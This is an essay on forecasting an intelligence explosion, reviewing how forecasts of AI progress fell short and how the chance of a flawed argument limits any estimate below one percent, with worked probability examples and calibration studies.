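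Most forecasts of AI progress have been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things they expected in six months took six to eighteen. The most striking miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In November 2026 Alpöge used Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

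LEAP's panellists made similar mistakes. At the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. A model reached 33 percent almost as soon as the survey closed, though the set had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five. Earlier models had solved three between them. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. Before that survey had finished, METR had already measured 3.1 hours.

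Todd acknowledges errors in his own forecasts. He predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September. He had also given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

His scoring has limits. He chose which forecasts to include, and he had argued publicly that AI would advance quickly. More importantly, the misses are not independent. If one unexpected development made models much better at checkable problems, it would have made the forecasts for mathematics, programming and long tasks wrong, and it should count as one surprise instead of three. Most of the forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now.

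### Why slow forecasts are only indirect evidence

Even if forecasters have been too cautious about AI, that doesn't mean their probabilities for an explosion are too low. The forecasts in Todd's comparison were about how good AI would be by a certain date. An explosion depends on whether better AI makes further progress faster, and AI can improve quickly for years without that.

After seeing how badly forecasts of slow progress did, a forecaster might raise the chance of full automation by 2030 from 10 to 40 percent. That would quadruple the overall probability of an explosion without changing the probability of an explosion given full automation.

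Some of the errors can be explained without any acceleration in progress. Todd admits that he had not fully appreciated how test scores rise when progress is steady. Going from 2 to 4 percent is about as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so a forecaster who expects a score of 10 percent to rise only to 12 will be surprised even if the trend has not changed.

Progress may also have outpaced forecasts because AI companies had more money than expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July. The companies could therefore afford more chips and staff than forecasters had assumed. If research effort and progress both exceeded expectations, the returns to that effort could be higher or lower than people thought, or the same.

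*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes an intelligence explosion in 2027. By Todd's account, the world has moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario described, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. But its accuracy so far is only weak evidence for the later parts of the scenario, including the explosion.

One recent miss bears more directly on the loop. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's study of Anthropic that progress there was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4 percent. This time the forecasters had underestimated AI's effect on AI research itself, which is a reason to raise the conditional probability as well as the chance of full automation. How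 much to raise it depends on how far one trusts METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and if the true figure is near the bottom of that range, the model was hardly wrong.

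## How sure one must be to say less than one percent

An estimate below one percent depends as much on how reliable the argument for it is as on the number the argument produces. A sceptic who gives a good argument more weight than the surveys still has to allow for the chance that the argument is wrong.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to include this kind of error. They were considering fears that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. When a safety report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

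P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a hidden flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Together these give a one in a million chance of catastrophe, a thousand times the report's own figure, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

The same formula works for an intelligence explosion. Suppose a sceptic has an argument from diminishing returns that puts the probability at 0.1 percent, trusts it at 90 percent, and would put the probability at 20 percent if it failed:

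0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 0.09% + 2% ≈ 2.1%

A more extreme argument would hardly lower the total. Even if it implied that an explosion was impossible, the total would still be 2 percent. To get below one percent, the sceptic has to trust the argument more or assign a lower probability to an explosion if the argument fails.

| Probability if the argument fails | Trust needed for a total below 1% |
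|---|---|
| 2% | 53% |
| 5% | 82% |
| 20% | 95.5% |
| 50% | 98.2% |

For someone who would put the probability of an intelligence explosion at 20 percent if Kruel's argument failed, a one in ten chance that it fails is enough to justify an estimate of 2 percent, twice Kruel's.

### Missing obstacles and missing routes

Ord and colleagues look for flaws in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was flawed when he estimated the age of the Earth from its heat. He got 20 to 40 million years, which was far too low, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory but left one reaction out of their model, so they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Calculation errors occur in routine work. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, and a check of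 papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11 percent of the statistical results.

Long arguments are especially prone to error. One safety analysis for an American collider took about 30 steps to show that the annual risk was below two in a billion. If each step had only a one in ten thousand chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the stated risk. The collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the safety case, which had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety even though nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny.

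With error rates like these, the correction would barely affect an estimate near one percent. If an argument has a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, and the probability of an intelligence explosion would be 20 percent in that case, the correction adds only 0.06 percentage points. The correction matters more here because arguments about future technology are much less reliable than those in particle physics. An argument about machines that don't exist yet seems likely to have more than a 10 percent chance of being flawed.

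The unknown unknowns that worried Kruel and Yudkowsky are mostly flaws in the forecaster's model. The forecaster may have missed an obstacle, which makes the estimate too high, or a route to an explosion, which makes it too low. These errors don't cancel when the estimate is very low. A missed obstacle that halves a probability of 0.1 percent removes 0.05 percentage points, but a missed route with a 5 percent chance of working adds about 5 points.

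For a high estimate the balance is reversed. The same obstacle would lower 60 percent to 30, and the same route would raise it only to 62. So a forecaster who is confident of an explosion should also correct for model error. Suppose a simulation gives 60 percent, the forecaster trusts it at 70 percent, and the probability is 5 percent if the simulation is wrong:

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 5% = 42% + 1.5% ≈ 44%

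Fast forecasts do go wrong in this way. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the rapid takeoff they had set in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in compute and staff.

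The correction lowers the confident forecast of 60 percent by about a quarter but multiplies the sceptical forecast of 0.1 percent by 21, so the formula is a bigger problem for the sceptic.

### How often people who are nearly certain are right

As the table above shows, someone whose fallback is 20 percent must trust an argument more than 95 percent to say less than one percent. People who claim that much confidence are usually overconfident. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analyzed more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over forty countries. The officials estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance, it was true less than 60 percent of the time. When they were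 completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Someone in that group who claimed 99 percent confidence was therefore probably right about three times in four at best. If a sceptic's trust in an argument were equally inflated, the earlier calculation would give

0.75 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 20% ≈ 5.1%

The officials were answering survey questions quickly, and a carefully considered argument should do better. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, when participants called an event 95 percent likely, it happened about 85 percent of the time. Their estimates were much closer than the officials', but they were still wrong three times as often as they expected.

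Friedman found that the officials were too ready to believe whatever statement they were shown. When half of them judged a claim and half judged its opposite, the two average probabilities added up to 110 percent. This helps the sceptic, because people with this bias would overrate a statement like "There will be an intelligence explosion." But when the officials gave a statement only a "remote chance" of being true, the lowest category on the scale, it was still true 12 percent of the time.

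Overconfidence is avoidable. Officials who spent two minutes reading about the errors of earlier participants became more cautious and more accurate, although on average they still did worse than if they had answered 50 percent to every question. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* cites evidence that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence. All three groups regularly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster can check hundreds of forecasts of a 1 percent chance of rain, but nobody can check forecasts of an intelligence explosion that way.

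Forecasts of ordinary AI progress are the nearest substitute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. One surprise proves little, because events with a 2 percent chance do sometimes happen, but across four AI benchmarks, including the olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of only 9.7 percent.

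The tournament also gives the sceptic some support. Forecasters expected far too much of green technology. The median superforecaster predicted that direct air capture plants would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple forecast of no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, so we can't use forecasters' records to decide whose estimate of an explosion to trust.

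AI may eventually help with this. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. It is still unknown how far that skill extends to unusual questions, including conditional ones such as what would follow full automation.

### What a sceptic can reply

The sceptic's best reply is that the fallback should be much lower than 20 percent. An intelligence explosion is an extraordinary event, and extraordinary events deserve very low starting probabilities. When an argument against one fails, we should return to that starting point. If it is 1 percent, the total is

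0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%

Very low probabilities are sometimes justified. A lottery ticket's chance of winning can be below one in a million, and we can calculate it because the tickets are equally likely to win and we know how many there are. We have no similar way to calculate how rare explosions are among worlds with automated researchers. A low starting probability is easiest to defend for growth that reaches infinity, or for an explosion within the next few months. It is harder to defend for several years of progress in one year at some point this century. By Hanson's account, economic growth has already sped up sharply twice without any machines that could do research.

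The sceptic can also object that the fallback is only a guess, and Ord and colleagues agree that it is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. But leaving it out and reporting 0.1 percent is no more neutral, because that assumes either that the argument can't fail or that its failure wouldn't change the probability.

A better way to lower the total is to find a second argument. Physicists did this for the Large Hadron Collider, arguing that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. The second argument is needed only if the first fails, and the third only if both fail.

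Suppose the sceptic adds a second argument, from a shortage of compute, to the one from diminishing returns. Each argument has a 90 percent chance of being sound, and either one, if sound, would lower the probability of an intelligence explosion to 0.1 percent. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 percent, and the overall probability falls to about 0.3 percent. But if the second argument fails half the time when the first does, the chance that both fail is 5 percent, and the overall probability is about 1.1 percent. The two arguments probably do share some flaws, because both assume that research by machines will resemble research by people.

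A third objection is that a threshold of one percent is easy to exploit. If a one in twenty chance of being wrong is enough to make a disaster worth attention, anyone with an alarming story can demand attention. Ord and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They reply that nobody can rule out that *not* dropping it will destroy the world either, so the two risks balance. An alarming story therefore needs a plausible mechanism that makes disaster more likely under one choice than the other.

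*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses the objection in terms of Pascal's mugging, adds that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. That reply is limited, since a person with an alarming story can claim any probability. Track records are a better defence. Someone who gives a 1 percent chance to each of a thousand alarming predictions should expect about ten to come true. If none do, they should give the next one much less than 1 percent.

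The method also applies to itself. A reader who gives it only a 50 percent chance of being right, and otherwise accepts the sceptic's 0.1 percent, should average 0.1 and 2.1 percent, which still gives about 1.1 percent.

### Whether a future discovery can have a probability

A more radical objection is that no number makes sense here. The physicist David Deutsch contrasts games such as Russian roulette, where we know all the possible outcomes, with events that depend on knowledge nobody has yet. The philosopher Karl Popper had argued that people can't predict the future growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in full would mean having already made it.

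Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a favourite example. In September 1994 Wiles was close to giving up on repairing a gap in the proof when he took a last look at why his approach had failed and suddenly saw how to make it work. Nobody was better placed to judge his chances that morning, yet he was close to despair. On this view, people who estimate the probability of an intelligence explosion likewise don't know whether the missing ideas are a day or a century away, and stating a probability doesn't make them any less ignorant.

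If this is right, the sceptic's claim fails too. "Less than one percent" is a probability, and a rather precise one, so someone who believes that future discoveries have no probability can't use that belief to call an explosion unlikely.

But the objection also implies that we should have no preference between the two sides of a bet on a future discovery. Suppose someone offers you odds of 100 to 1 on whether a commercial fusion plant will be running by 2030, and lets you choose either side. Most people would care a great deal which side they took. That preference can be more than a feeling even if it tells us nothing about the physics, because a probability describes how strongly the available evidence supports an outcome, and the evidence about fusion isn't evenly balanced.

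The Wiles example is also weaker than it seems. He wasn't trying to estimate a probability, and he did take that last look. A single surprise doesn't show that estimates are useless. Insurers can set premiums without knowing which house will burn, and a forecaster can estimate how quickly a field produces improvements without knowing what the next one will be. The returns to research effort, r, summarize many discoveries, most of them small.

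How much people already know also matters. In 1839 nobody could have said anything useful about nuclear weapons. By 1933, soon after the discovery of the neutron, the physicist Leo Szilard could foresee a chain reaction. Even defenders of the objection tend to accept such cases, on the grounds that the essential discovery had already happened. Evidence can help us judge whether AI research in 2026 is closer to nuclear physics in 1839 or in 1933.

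*Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities* describes a distinction some writers make between risk, where we have probabilities, and uncertainty, where we don't. It rejects any sharp line between the two, but allows that acting as if there were one may sometimes be useful. Governments can't avoid the problem by refusing to estimate, because doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* draws a comparison with the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. They had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

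### Ranges instead of single numbers

One alternative is to list the plausible outcomes without weighting them. This avoids false precision, but it gives a government no way to decide how much to spend on preparing for each. A range of probabilities keeps more of the information. Froolow, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, estimates a 1.6 percent chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI but prefers to show the whole spread, because a single average can hide uncertainty spanning several orders of magnitude.

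The average still matters for decisions. Suppose a forecaster considers three models equally plausible, and the probabilities they give for an explosion are 0.1, 0.5 and 30 percent. The right model probably gives a figure below one percent, since two of the three do, but the forecaster's overall probability is the average, about 10 percent. So a sceptic whose range starts below one percent may not be justified in saying that the overall probability is less than one percent.

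Ranges can be overconfident too. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 16 questions on a forecasting website where the forecasters' range should have contained the answer half the time. It contained the answer for two questions instead of about eight. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports better results from AI experts surveyed in 2016, whose 90 percent ranges had missed only once, though a second survey made the author doubt how much skill was involved.

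People could later check these ranges, but nobody can check a range for the probability of an explosion in the same way, since the explosion will either happen or not. Forecasters can learn more by giving ranges for quantities that they will be able to measure soon. Carlini (2025) asked readers to do this for 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, requesting a 90 percent range for each quantity instead of a best guess. Forecasts of such quantities are sometimes close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40 percent, and the best score was 40.7, but the median for a test of cybersecurity skills was 20 points too low.

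Someone who doubts that an explosion will happen could likewise forecast a range for next year's growth in algorithmic efficiency or for the speed-up from AI at a leading company. If the results fell within those ranges year after year, others would have reason to put more than 90 percent confidence in the sceptic's argument.
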